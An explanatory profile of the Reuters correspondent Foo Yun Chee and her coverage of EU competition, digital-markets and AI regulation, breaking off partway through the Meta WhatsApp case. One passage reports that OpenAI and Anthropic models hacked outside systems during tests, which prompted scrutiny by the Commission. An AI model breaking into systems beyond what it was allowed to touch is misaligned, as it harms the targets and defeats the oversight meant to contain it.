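# Foo Yun Chee: Reuters correspondent in Brussels on EU competition and technology

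## Who is Foo Yun Chee, and what does her job cover?

Foo Yun Chee is a journalist who covers competition and technology regulation in Europe for Reuters. She reports from Brussels, the seat of the European Commission. The Commission, the European Union's executive, rules on large mergers, fines companies that break EU competition law, and enforces much of the EU's law on technology. Reuters gave her the title of European competition correspondent in 2023. In recent years she has also begun to cover the regulation of artificial intelligence.

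Most of what is public about her career comes from one short notice in Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows business journalists. The site announced her new title and said she would cover competition and technology rules "on a pan-European level". By then she had spent more than 20 years at Reuters, starting as a correspondent and later working as a senior competition correspondent. She graduated from the National University of Singapore.

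Her promotion became public on or just before Thursday 6 April 2023. The notice is undated, but Talking Biz News listed it in a Thursday round-up beside news of that year's Knight-Bagehot fellows, business journalists whom Columbia University funds for a year of study. Roush (2023) published that news in *Knight-Bagehot names its 2023-'24 fellows* on Wednesday 5 April, and Ahmed (2023) compiled the next Monday's round-up, *Talking Biz News Today*, on 10 April, so the Thursday round-up appeared on 6 April. The date also implies that she joined Reuters no later than the spring of 2003.

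Foo seems to have covered much the same subjects before her promotion as after it. In the spring of 2020, the *Latest News* page of the Australian technology site iTnews was already carrying her stories on coronavirus-tracking apps, a consumer group's warning about Google's purchase of Fitbit, and Google's views on AI law. Her Japan Times stories date back to a November 2014 analysis of Google's troubles in Europe, and later ones cover the G7 tax deal and Russian gas supplies. Insurance Journal's *Articles by Foo Yun Chee* lists older stories. One reports the 561-million-euro fine that the Commission imposed on Microsoft in March 2013. Another is probably older still, because it concerns Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch financial group that broke up in the 2008 crisis.

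The notice lists no earlier postings or awards and gives no year for her arrival in Brussels. A December 2020 story of hers has a Brussels dateline, the place name that opens an agency report, so she was reporting from the city well before the promotion. The Fortis story would be consistent with a period covering companies in the Low Countries, but a reporter in several other places could have written it, so it isn't enough to establish where she was posted.

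### What a news agency sells

A news agency like Reuters sells each story to many customers, who print it under their own headlines. Thomson Reuters' *Alessandra Galloni appointed editor-in-chief of Reuters* (2021) put the newsroom at 2,500 journalists in 200 locations. Because its customers share the cost, an agency can keep a specialist in Brussels for merger cases alone, which few newspapers could afford.

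Foo Yun Chee's name appears in publications that do not employ her because they reprint Reuters stories. In March 2024 she reported that Apple, Meta and Google were about to face investigations under a new EU law. Insurance Journal, an American trade magazine, ran the story, and so did the technology site iTnews Asia, as its *Foo Yun Chee* page shows. Some outlets credit only the agency, which makes it hard to tell from reprints how much she has written.

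Besides news outlets, Reuters supplies banks, funds and trading firms, whose staff read its headlines on the same screens that show them prices. Its stories are designed for these readers, so in Foo Yun Chee's *Major telcos urge EU's von der Leyen to ease merger rules* (2025), a code follows each company's name, such as DTEGn.DE for Deutsche Telekom and VOD.L for Vodafone. The code identifies the listed share so that software can link the story to the right price. These customers also influence how the newsroom is run. According to The Baron's *Reuters chief changes top team in drive for 'speedy and smart' newsroom* (2021), Reuters reshuffled its senior editors that year to concentrate on breaking news and specialist beats and to meet the needs of its major customers.

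Traders pay for early word of a Commission decision because a takeover usually cannot go ahead without one. Suppose a company's shares would be worth 70 euros on their own and a bidder offers 100. If the market puts the chance of the deal going through at *p*, the shares should trade at roughly 70 + 30*p*. At a price of 91, investors are betting on a 70% chance. If a credible report that the Commission will approve the deal raises that chance to 90%, the fair price becomes 97, a gain of about 6.6% for whoever bought at 91. A trader who reads the same report a few minutes later finds the shares already at 97. (The sum ignores interest, and the other regulators who may have to agree.)

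Even a hint about policy can move markets. Reuters' *European telecom stocks rally on merger optimism* reports that Vodafone rose as much as 7% and BT 2.8% in one day. Two London traders attributed the rally to an earlier Reuters report on a Commission document, suggesting that the EU might relax its rules on telecoms mergers. The EU had not made a decision, and no deal had been proposed.

Lawyers buy this kind of news to help them advise clients. A firm advising on one merger wants to know what concessions the Commission has just demanded in another, and a firm representing a rival of the merging companies wants to know while there is still time to object. There is enough demand to support news services that cover little else. MLex, for instance, has kept reporters on regulation in several capitals. *Laurel Henning*, a profile on the site of the legal publisher LexisNexis, describes an MLex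 correspondent who spent five years in Brussels covering only energy and climate policy before moving to competition law in Sydney. Foo Yun Chee therefore competes with specialists as well as with other general news agencies.

### Why one reporter can cover so much

In Brussels, mergers, cartels, telecoms and online platforms are close to being a single beat, because the European Commission decides most of the cases and drafts the laws behind them. A reporter who knows how the Commission works, and who there will take a call, can follow its work across all four fields.

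Temu, a Chinese online retailer, has faced two EU cases under separate laws, both enforced by the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026) reports that the Commission raided the company in December 2025 in an investigation of foreign subsidies, then charged it the following July with failing to cooperate, which can bring a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. The Commission had already fined Temu 200 million euros in May over illegal products on its platform. Temu denies receiving unfair subsidies and says it complied with the requests for information. The work also extends beyond technology. AFP's *EU hits France's Sanofi with flu vaccine antitrust probe* (2026) covers an investigation into how the drug company promoted a vaccine.

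In telecoms, the European Commission both reviews mergers and drafts the rules. Foo Yun Chee covered both roles in an October 2025 story. The heads of Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Vodafone and other companies urged the Commission to loosen its merger policy as it prepared to propose a new telecoms law, the Digital Networks Act.

Some of her subjects fall outside the Commission's authority. National regulators enforce most privacy law, and courts hear claims between companies. In July 2023, a few months after her beat became pan-European, she covered a British class action against Apple over its app store fees, according to Insurance Journal.

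### How a merger review runs

The Commission reviews only deals above a certain size. Under the main test, the companies must together have worldwide sales of more than 5 billion euros a year, and at least two of them must each have EU sales of more than 250 million euros. Smaller deals normally go to national authorities, as do those in which every company does more than two-thirds of its EU business in the same country.

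The companies usually begin with informal talks, which can last months, and then formally notify the Commission of the deal. After that, officials have 25 working days for the first phase, or 35 if the companies offer remedies, which are concessions such as selling a business. The officials send questionnaires to customers and rivals and ask whether the deal would significantly impede competition. The companies may not complete the deal until the Commission approves it, and it approves most deals in this first phase.

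If serious doubts remain, the Commission opens a second phase of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125. It can also stop the clock while it waits for information, so a difficult review may take far longer than you would expect from the legal timetable. When the case team still sees a problem, it sends the companies a statement of objections, which formally sets out the case against the deal. The companies reply in writing and may ask for a hearing. They can also offer better remedies, and the Commission then asks rivals and customers whether these would work.

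The Commission can approve a deal as it stands, approve it on condition that the companies carry out their remedies, or block it. Law360's *SocGen, Vodafone Get EU Approval For German Fiber Co. Buy* reports an unconditional approval, for a bank and a telecoms company that wanted joint ownership of a fibre network. Foo Yun Chee covered an example of the conditional route, the insurance broker Aon's 30-billion-dollar bid for Willis Towers Watson, and Insurance Journal carried her stories about a coming full-scale investigation in December 2020 and a likely conditional approval the next April. Bell (2016), in *Has Europe Seen the End of its Telecoms Merger Heyday?*, describes how the Commission blocked the sale of the British mobile operator O2 to the owner of its rival Three, for fear of higher prices and less choice. Companies can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's courts, but few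 deals are still in place by the time the courts rule.

### How an antitrust case runs

Regulators review a merger to assess what the deal might do, whereas an antitrust case concerns what companies have already done. EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition, and secret price-fixing cartels are the clearest example. It also forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, though having one is legal.

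Many cases start with a complaint from a rival or a customer. In July 2023, for example, the German video-conferencing company alfaview complained that Microsoft was bundling its Teams app with other products. Cartel cases often start when a member of the cartel confesses, since the first to do so can escape a fine. The Commission can also act without a complaint. Officials ask for documents, and sometimes raid offices, before deciding whether to open a formal investigation. Opening one means only that the Commission thinks the matter is worth pursuing.

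The Commission can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a company during an investigation, if waiting would do serious and irreparable harm to competition. It rarely does so, but EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission used this power to make Meta give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp again.

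The next step is the statement of objections, which works as a charge sheet in an antitrust case. The company sees the Commission's evidence, replies in writing, and may defend itself at a closed hearing. In December 2023, Foo Yun Chee reported in a story run by iTnews Asia that Google had called a possible break-up order disproportionate. A company can also offer commitments at this stage. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case without a fine or a finding that the company broke the law.

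Otherwise the Commission issues a decision or drops the case. If it decides against the company, it orders the company to stop the conduct and may fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. In March 2024, for example, the Commission fined Apple 1.84 billion euros after a complaint by the music service Spotify. Appeals go to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, and from there to the Court of Justice on points of law.

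Antitrust investigations, unlike merger reviews, have no deadline. The Commission investigates, brings the charges and decides the case itself, and a court becomes involved only on appeal. Critics have long objected to this arrangement. For a reporter, it means that the Commission holds the news for years, and that the other people who know it include the company's lawyers, the complainants and the national authorities the Commission must consult before deciding.

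### Rules set in advance

The Digital Markets Act, or DMA, came out of frustration with how slowly EU antitrust cases moved. The Commission opened its case over Google's favouring of its own shopping service in search results in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and won the last appeal only in September 2024, long after the market had changed.

The DMA instead sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, the companies behind the largest online platforms. The Commission presumes a company to be a gatekeeper if, among other things, it has a market value of at least 75 billion euros, or EU sales of 7.5 billion a year, and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Once named, a gatekeeper has six months to comply. It may not rank its own services above those of rivals, for instance, and it must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere.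 The Commission has to show only that the gatekeeper broke a duty, without defining a market or proving that anyone suffered harm. The fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), companies argue over whom and what the law covers at the start of a case, where such arguments once came at the end. Apple, for example, disputed the Commission's view that its five app stores were a single service. The process is faster than the old one, but it can still take more than two years. The Commission opened DMA investigations of Google's search results and app store in March 2024 and fined the company in July 2026, by 890 million euros according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*. In October the Commission was still "in dialogue" with Google over the changes it had to make, Reuters' *EU Commission is in dialogue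 with Google, spokesperson says* (2026) reports. Although the DMA's legal test differs from that of antitrust law, news stories often call DMA penalties "antitrust" fines, as one of Foo Yun Chee's did in July 2025 when Apple went to court over a penalty of 500 million euros.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It also sets duties in advance, but they don't depend on market power, so the law can cover small companies as well as large ones. It is closer to a product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Their makers must assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The most capable of these models count as posing systemic risk, and their developers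 must also test them for serious dangers, limit those dangers and report grave incidents. National authorities police most of the high-risk uses, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models, so the largest AI developers answer to the institution that Foo Yun Chee already covered.

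## Which companies and officials does she cover, and how do her early reports hold up?

Google appears in more of Foo Yun Chee's reprinted stories than any other company, and she has followed one dispute over its online advertising business for years. Google runs both the tools that websites use to sell advertising space and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for it. In February 2022 she reported that the European Publishers Council, a trade group, had complained to the Commission about this business, as a dated list at Insurance Journal shows. In 2023 a source told her that the Commission might order Google to sell part of the business. In February 2024 she covered a lawsuit in which 32 media groups, including Axel Springer, demanded 2.1 billion euros from Google. The Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Google likely to be hit with first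 EU antitrust fine* (2025).

In March 2024 she reported Apple's first EU antitrust penalty, a 1.84-billion-euro fine in the Spotify case. Six months later she covered two judgments that the EU's top court delivered on the same day, upholding the Commission's order that Apple pay Ireland 13 billion euros in back taxes and the 2.42-billion-euro fine on Google over its shopping service. In April 2025 she and Jan Strupczewski, a Reuters colleague, reported the first fines under the DMA. Apple had to pay 500 million euros for stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between a subscription and personalised ads. Insurance Journal carried all of these stories.

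Many of her other stories begin with a complaint from a customer or rival. In April 2024 iTnews Asia ran two about Broadcom, an American chip and software company that had changed the licensing terms of its VMware cloud software. European business users complained, the Commission questioned Broadcom, and within a week she reported that critics had rejected the company's licensing changes. After alfaview complained about Microsoft's Teams app, she covered Microsoft's decision to sell Teams separately from Office in Europe. The Japan Times printed her April 2024 story on Microsoft separating the two worldwide.

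Telecoms operators had lobbied for a levy on large technology companies to help pay for 5G and broadband networks, but she reported in June 2023 that most EU governments opposed it. Outside the technology sector, she wrote about Insurance Ireland, an association of insurers that faced antitrust charges and offered to open its data-sharing platform to non-members, and about a court ruling that the truck maker Scania must share vehicle data with repair shops.

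The outlets that reprint her work chose these stories, so the mix reflects their readers' interests as well as her beat. Insurance Journal followed Aon's bid for Willis Towers Watson closely because both companies are insurance brokers. She may have written as often about a merger of shipping lines or brewers without a trade magazine reprinting her reports.

### The commissioners

Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician who ran EU competition policy from 2014 to 2024, is often the subject of these stories. When EU governments and lawmakers agreed on the DMA in March 2022, Foo Yun Chee described it as Vestager's proposal. In January 2024, iTnews Asia ran a story about Vestager's plans to meet the heads of large technology companies in the United States. Insurance Journal's headline presented the two court rulings of September 2024 as her triumph. Such stories might suggest that Vestager had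 more formal power than she did, since the competition commissioner proposes decisions that all the commissioners adopt together.

Teresa Ribera, a Spanish politician, took over the post in December 2024. Two of Foo Yun Chee's 2025 stories about Google based on unnamed sources, from February and September, do not mention Ribera. Both describe what "the Commission" was preparing, and the only person they quote by name is Oliver Bethell, a competition director at Google. That is natural enough while officials are still drafting and no commissioner wants to be seen announcing the result. Ribera spoke publicly once the decision was made, in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google and published statements from her and from Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, who shares responsibility for the DMA.

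In June 2023 Foo Yun Chee reported that Thierry Breton, the industry commissioner until 2024, would press Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, over online content targeting children. In November, according to Insurance Journal's listing, she quoted Breton's call for TikTok to "spare no effort" against disinformation.

### Aon's bid for Willis Towers Watson

Aon announced its $30 billion bid in March 2020. The two companies were the world's second- and third-largest insurance brokers, which arrange cover for clients such as airlines and manufacturers. Together they would have overtaken the leader, Marsh & McLennan.

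On 15 December 2020 Foo Yun Chee reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Aon's bid for Willis Towers Watson faced a full-scale investigation. The European Commission opened one six days later, according to its *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2024). Her forecast was fairly safe, because Aon had let the deadline for first-phase concessions pass the day before her report, as she noted in the story, carried by Insurance Journal. Aon confirmed the investigation but still expected approval "without any divestitures", according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Confirms EU Antitrust Probe of Merger with Willis Towers Watson* (2020).

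Her report of 3 March 2021 is harder to score. Its first sentence said without qualification that Aon would face a list of objections, and two people told her that the Commission was preparing the charge sheet. It said only further down that Aon could avoid the charges by offering concessions in time. Aon offered them on 9 April, and the hearing officer's timeline contains no statement of objections, so someone who read only the first sentence would have expected charges that never came.

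Another detail in the same story held up very well. A second source told her that the Commission wanted Willis to part with its reinsurance business, which arranges insurance for insurers, and that Aon had refused. Insurance Journal's *Aon's $30B Bid for Willis Towers Watson Faces EU Antitrust Warning* (2021) carried this five weeks before Aon gave in and made that business the largest item in its offer.

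The Commission began asking rivals and customers about the offer on 12 April, so many outsiders then knew what was in it. The next day, people told Foo Yun Chee that it might not be enough. One of them argued in some detail that Aon should also sell Willis' British business and its global network. Two weeks later, Foo Yun Chee (2021), in *EU Inquires About 9 Potential Buyers of Assets in Aon-Willis Deal*, described part of the Commission's questionnaire. In it, the Commission named nine brokers from France, Germany, Britain and the United States, including the American broker Gallagher, and asked which would make a suitable buyer.

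By 28 April her sources expected a conditional approval. Foo Yun Chee (2021) reported that the Commission had asked for "some tweaks" but was unlikely to demand further concessions, and that it no longer had reason to issue charges. Nine days later the Capitol Forum, a specialist news service, reported the same expectation in *Aon/Willis Towers Watson* (2021) and added that Vestager was said to support it. Aon submitted a revised offer on 12 May. In July the Commission approved the deal on condition that Aon carried out that offer, with Gallagher buying most of the assets. Customers had picked Gallagher as the most suitable buyer, according to the Commission's announcement, *Mergers*. The critic from mid-April got only part of what he or she wanted, because the sales included Willis' British cyber-insurance business but not its British business as a whole.

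Her December estimate that a full investigation takes about five months proved too short in the Aon case, mainly because the Commission suspended the deadline for two months while it waited for information. On 14 April Insurance Journal gave the deadline for a decision as 12 July, and by the end of the month she was reporting 27 July. The hearing officer's timeline shows that the Commission had extended the investigation by ten working days on 13 April, at Aon's request.

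The merger still failed. The US Department of Justice sued to block it in June 2021, and the companies abandoned it on 26 July, according to Clifford Chance's *Aon and Willis Towers Watson Mutually Agree to Terminate Merger* (2021). Aon paid Willis a $1 billion termination fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aon, Willis Towers Watson to Terminate Combination Pact* (2021). Foo Yun Chee had been right about the Commission, and had called its approval "a key hurdle", not the last one. Her March story had also mentioned the Australian regulator's concerns. But Willis' shares rose 2.9% after her April report, and anyone who bought them expecting the takeover was wrong about the deal despite being right about the Commission.

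### Apple, Meta and Google

Three more of her source stories can be checked against later outcomes. Even with the Aon reports, these are only a handful, chosen because they were prominent and easy to check, so they can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate. A fair test would need every source story she has written, including any whose predicted events never happened and that no one had reason to reprint.

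Foo Yun Chee (2024) reported in *Apple, Meta, Google set to face EU Digital Markets Act probes* that the Commission would probably announce investigations of the three companies within days. People with direct knowledge of the matter also told her that decisions would follow before Vestager left office in November 2024. The Commission opened the investigations on 25 March 2024, three days after Insurance Journal ran the story, but the decisions came later than forecast, in April 2025 for Apple and Meta and in July 2026 for Google. The sources' timeline was ambitious, since under the DMA the Commission only has to try to finish such cases within twelve months.

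Her report on AdX differs from the others because it described something that had already happened in private. In September 2024, Foo and Godoy reported in *Google offered to sell part of ad tech business* that Google had offered to sell AdX to end the Commission's investigation, and that European publishers had rejected the offer as too small. They cited two sources with direct knowledge. In the Deccan Herald's version, *Google offered to sell part of ad tech business* (2024), three antitrust lawyers said that Google had never before offered to sell an asset in an antitrust case.

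Later events are consistent with the AdX report but don't confirm it. The Commission fined Google a year later, so the company had evidently not avoided a fine by selling AdX. In November 2025 Google proposed to let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders, and to make its advertising tools work better with those of other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google Offers Ad Tech Tweaks in €3 Billion EU Antitrust Fight* (2025) describes this as stopping short of the partial break-up that regulators favoured. A company may well offer more to avoid a fine than after receiving one, so the smaller public proposal doesn't show that Google never made the larger private offer.

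On 24 February 2025 Insurance Journal published her report that the Commission was about to charge Google under the DMA. Three people told her that Google's changes to its search results had not satisfied the Commission or Google's rivals. On 19 March the Commission accused Google of favouring its own services in search results, the subject she had named. It also brought charges over Google's app store, which her story had mentioned only as a separate investigation. One source had expected the Commission to decide the Apple and Meta cases first, but it charged Google five weeks before it fined those companies.

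The charges of March 2025 settled that forecast. In July 2026 the Commission found in two decisions that Google had broken the law, and fined it 460 million euros over search and 430 million over the app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Foo Yun Chee had reported in September 2025, ten months before the fines, that a fine over search was likely "in the coming months", though her sources also said that the Commission was in no hurry, given the Trump administration's criticism and the trade dispute with the United States.

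After the fines, Google had 60 days to comply, and the Commission was still assessing changes the company had begun to test. Google rejected the findings and was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land (2026). It argued that it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from its European search results. Bethell had made much the same argument in the blog post that Foo Yun Chee cited in February 2025, warning that users could lose some helpful features if Google made further changes.

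Her sources were most accurate about the next formal step, such as an investigation, charges or an approval, and least accurate about dates further ahead. Officials drafting a document know roughly what is in it, but they know much less about when their superiors will sign it, because that also depends on the company's next offer and, in Google's case, on Washington.

### What an unnamed source can tell a reader

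In its published Handbook of Journalism, Reuters tells reporters to name their sources where they can, and to use an unnamed source only for reliable, newsworthy information they could not get otherwise. The unnamed source should have direct knowledge of the matter or represent an authority that does. A story that rests on one unnamed person is meant to be an exception and needs a supervisor's approval. Reporters must also give the people and companies they write about a chance to respond. These rules let an editor check a source whom the reader can't, so the reader relies on the newsroom's judgement as well as the reporter's.

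The number of sources is a less useful guide to a report's accuracy than what those sources could have known. Foo Yun Chee's June 2023 story about a possible forced sale of Google's advertising business cited a single source. On 14 June the Commission charged Google and gave its preliminary view that only such a sale would solve the problem. The forecast of DMA decisions by November 2024 came from several people with direct knowledge, but it proved wrong. In the Aon case, one person was enough to describe the questionnaire because the document already existed and the person only had to report what was in it.

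A second news organisation reporting the same story doesn't always add much either. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google to Be Hit by First Probes Under EU Digital Law* (21 March 2024) reported that the two companies were about to face DMA investigations. The two newsrooms may have had separate sources, but the same few people may have spoken to both, in which case the agreement between the stories confirms very little.

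Almost everyone who knows about a case has an interest in how it ends. The person who told Foo Yun Chee that Aon's offer did not "reflect market reality" wanted Aon to sell more, and the Commission was then collecting opinions on whether it should. Publishing the complaint could have strengthened the case for larger sales. Word of the AdX offer could have helped Google look cooperative, or helped the publishers explain why they wanted more. A report that the Commission is drafting a fine puts pressure on a company to improve its proposal, and she reported in September 2025 that Google could still avoid a fine by doing so. These motives don't identify her sources, and a source with a motive can still be telling the truth.

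Leaks can also affect whether a deal happens. Aon dropped an approach to Willis in 2019 after news of it reached the press, as Foo Yun Chee noted in her first story on Aon's later bid.

She reports companies' replies even when they reveal little. The Commission and Aon declined to comment on the expected investigation, the threatened charges and the expected approval. They gave the same answer whether or not the forecast came true, so their refusals don't indicate whether a forecast was right. For the story about possible buyers, Gallagher said it did not comment on market speculation, and it later became the buyer. Google referred her to earlier comments by Bethell, which put its argument into the story without confirming that a charge or a fine was coming.

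## How did AI regulation become part of her beat?

Foo Yun Chee came to cover AI regulation through her existing work. She followed EU laws as they moved between the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments, and she covered competition cases against large technology companies. By 2020, AI had begun to feature in both the laws and the cases.

Some of her AI stories are older than the AI Act. In January 2020, when the Commission was considering a temporary ban on facial recognition, she reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, supported the idea and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was unenthusiastic. The Japan Times printed that story. In June 2022 it printed another, in which she reported, based on a document she had seen, that Google, Facebook and Twitter would have to act against deepfakes (convincing fake images or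 recordings) or risk EU fines.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Margrethe Vestager presented it with Thierry Breton, the industry commissioner. Within days, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks that EU institutions respect privacy, called for a ban on facial recognition in public places, and Foo Yun Chee reported the call. The ban would have been stricter than the Commission's draft, which allowed the police some exceptions.

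That draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and barely covered general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this gap obvious, and members of the Parliament set out to cover these models. In May 2023 she reported with her Reuters colleagues Martin Coulter and Supantha Mukherjee that lawmakers had moved closer to rules for tools like ChatGPT.

Governments and lawmakers agreed on a text that December, but both sides still had to approve it. On 2 February 2024, according to Insurance Journal, an EU diplomatic source told her that France would back the law on strict conditions. France had worried that duties on general-purpose models would hold back its AI companies. Its position mattered because any four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population could have blocked the law. On 13 February, she reported that two parliamentary committees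 had approved the text.

In February 2025 she wrote about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap chatbot had become popular a few weeks earlier. Europe's privacy watchdog had warned that national regulators might take further action against the company. Privacy law already applied to chatbots, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for another six months.

On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before those duties began, Insurance Journal ran her report that the Commission had issued guidelines for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The guidelines advised developers on how to meet the duties already in the law and added no new ones.

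A year later, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo Yun Chee listed the dangers that these developers have to address: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, threats to basic rights and to European cybersecurity, and AI acting outside human control. The law does not set an acceptable level for any of them. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, developers set their own limits and explain them to the Commission.

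### "There is no pause"

In the summer of 2025, some companies and several EU governments were pressing the Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act. On 4 July, Foo Yun Chee (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* that it would not. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the Commission, ruled out a grace period and told journalists: "There is no pause." He said the first provisions had applied since February, the duties for general-purpose models would begin in August, and those for high-risk AI would follow in August 2026.

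Less than five months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027, Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters on 19 November in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*. The delay would cover AI used in job applications, exams, credit checks, health services and policing. Foo Yun Chee contributed to the story. Supantha Mukherjee and Bart Meijer have the byline, but the credit at the end also names her and Jan Strupczewski in Brussels.

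On 7 May 2026, after nine hours of negotiations, governments and lawmakers agreed on AI rules that Foo Yun Chee, in a report under her own byline, called "watered-down". Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in late July, days before the old deadline.

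The negotiators loosened the law, removing machinery because other EU rules already cover it, but they also banned AI that makes sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced such images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended the whole package as making innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", according to The Stack's *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road*. Foo Yun Chee also reported criticism that Europe was caving in to large technology companies, but she did not name the critics.

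The July 2025 report was accurate despite the delay. Regnier did say there would be no pause, and Foo attributed that position to the Commission in her first sentence. Regnier was also right about the law as it then stood. Two of his three dates held, and the third moved only because the Parliament and the governments amended the law.

A reader who took the statement as a forecast would still have been misled, because a spokesperson gives the Commission's position on the day, and the Commission later changed its mind. Foo's first sentence did give readers a reason for caution by mentioning that several governments wanted a pause. Those governments would have a vote on any amendment, so their wishes were at least as good a guide to the timetable as Regnier's assurance.

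### Enforcement, and who reported it

The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Its AI Office does this work and was hiring 38 more people as the powers began, Fortune (2026) reported.

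Several Reuters reporters cover this subject, including Inti Landauro, who was following the Commission's talks with AI developers in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported in April that the discussions included models not yet available in Europe. Meijer, who had co-written the November story on the delay, edited the April story. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings without discussing access. Regnier was the source for both stories, and he was speaking to the whole Brussels press corps, so Reuters didn't need a specialist to cover them.

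The talks became more urgent in July. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo Yun Chee covered the Commission's response on 31 July. Officials she did not name told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and that it might "follow up more formally".

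Two details in that story could confuse a newcomer. Her first sentence said the AI Act requires close monitoring of "high-risk systems", but the Act's duties for those systems had just been postponed, and the hacking incidents concern its duties for models with systemic risk. She also gave the full range of fines under the Act, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but the maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the 3% figure is higher because each has turnover above 500 million euros.

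Other newsrooms reported most of what came next. In late August MLex reported that the Commission had sent questions about safety, security and training methods to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. In October Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen had disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

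The latest news came from Bloomberg, whose reporter Gian Volpicelli wrote on Friday 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. He cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the report the same day and credited Bloomberg, so its story does not confirm the original. The Greek version, Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), gives Reuters as its source but names no reporter, so there is no basis for attributing the Reuters story to Foo Yun Chee.

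A Commission spokesperson gave a more limited account, telling Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December). That is compatible with an investigation in preparation, since the Commission does not normally announce one before deciding to open it.

If the Commission goes ahead, it will face a dispute over the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. Regnier took a broad view in April, when he said that Anthropic's commitments under the code of practice covered risks from services that "may or may not be offered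 in Europe". However, a commitment under a voluntary code is a weaker basis for a fine than a duty in the Act, and no court has ruled on how far the research exemption extends.

### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

The first question about AI in competition law was about control. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI without buying it, and in November 2023 it joined the board as an observer, which allowed it to attend meetings and see confidential papers but not to vote. Regulators in the EU, Britain and the United States wanted to know how much influence the arrangement gave Microsoft.

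The Commission can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains control of another, and in June 2024 Vestager said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. An investment that doesn't give control can still harm competition, for example if it comes with exclusive contracts, but the Commission would have to bring an antitrust case.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Foo Yun Chee's story, which The Japan Times ran on 11 July, linked the decision to concerns among British and American regulators. Leaving the board removed one visible sign of Microsoft's influence but did not change its investment in OpenAI or the companies' commercial agreements.

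### Meta and the rival assistants on WhatsApp

Her most detailed AI story in competition law concerns WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Businesses can connect their systems to it through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API, which lets an airline, for example, answer passengers' questions in a chat. AI developers used the same interface to let WhatsApp users message their assistants. In October 2025 Meta barred rival AI assistants from the interface but exempted its own, Meta AI.

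Three small companies complained to the Commission. One was The Interaction Company of California, which makes an assistant called Poke. The others were a French start-up called Agentik and a Spanish rival. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and sent Meta a statement of objections on 9 February 2026, warning that it might impose interim measures.

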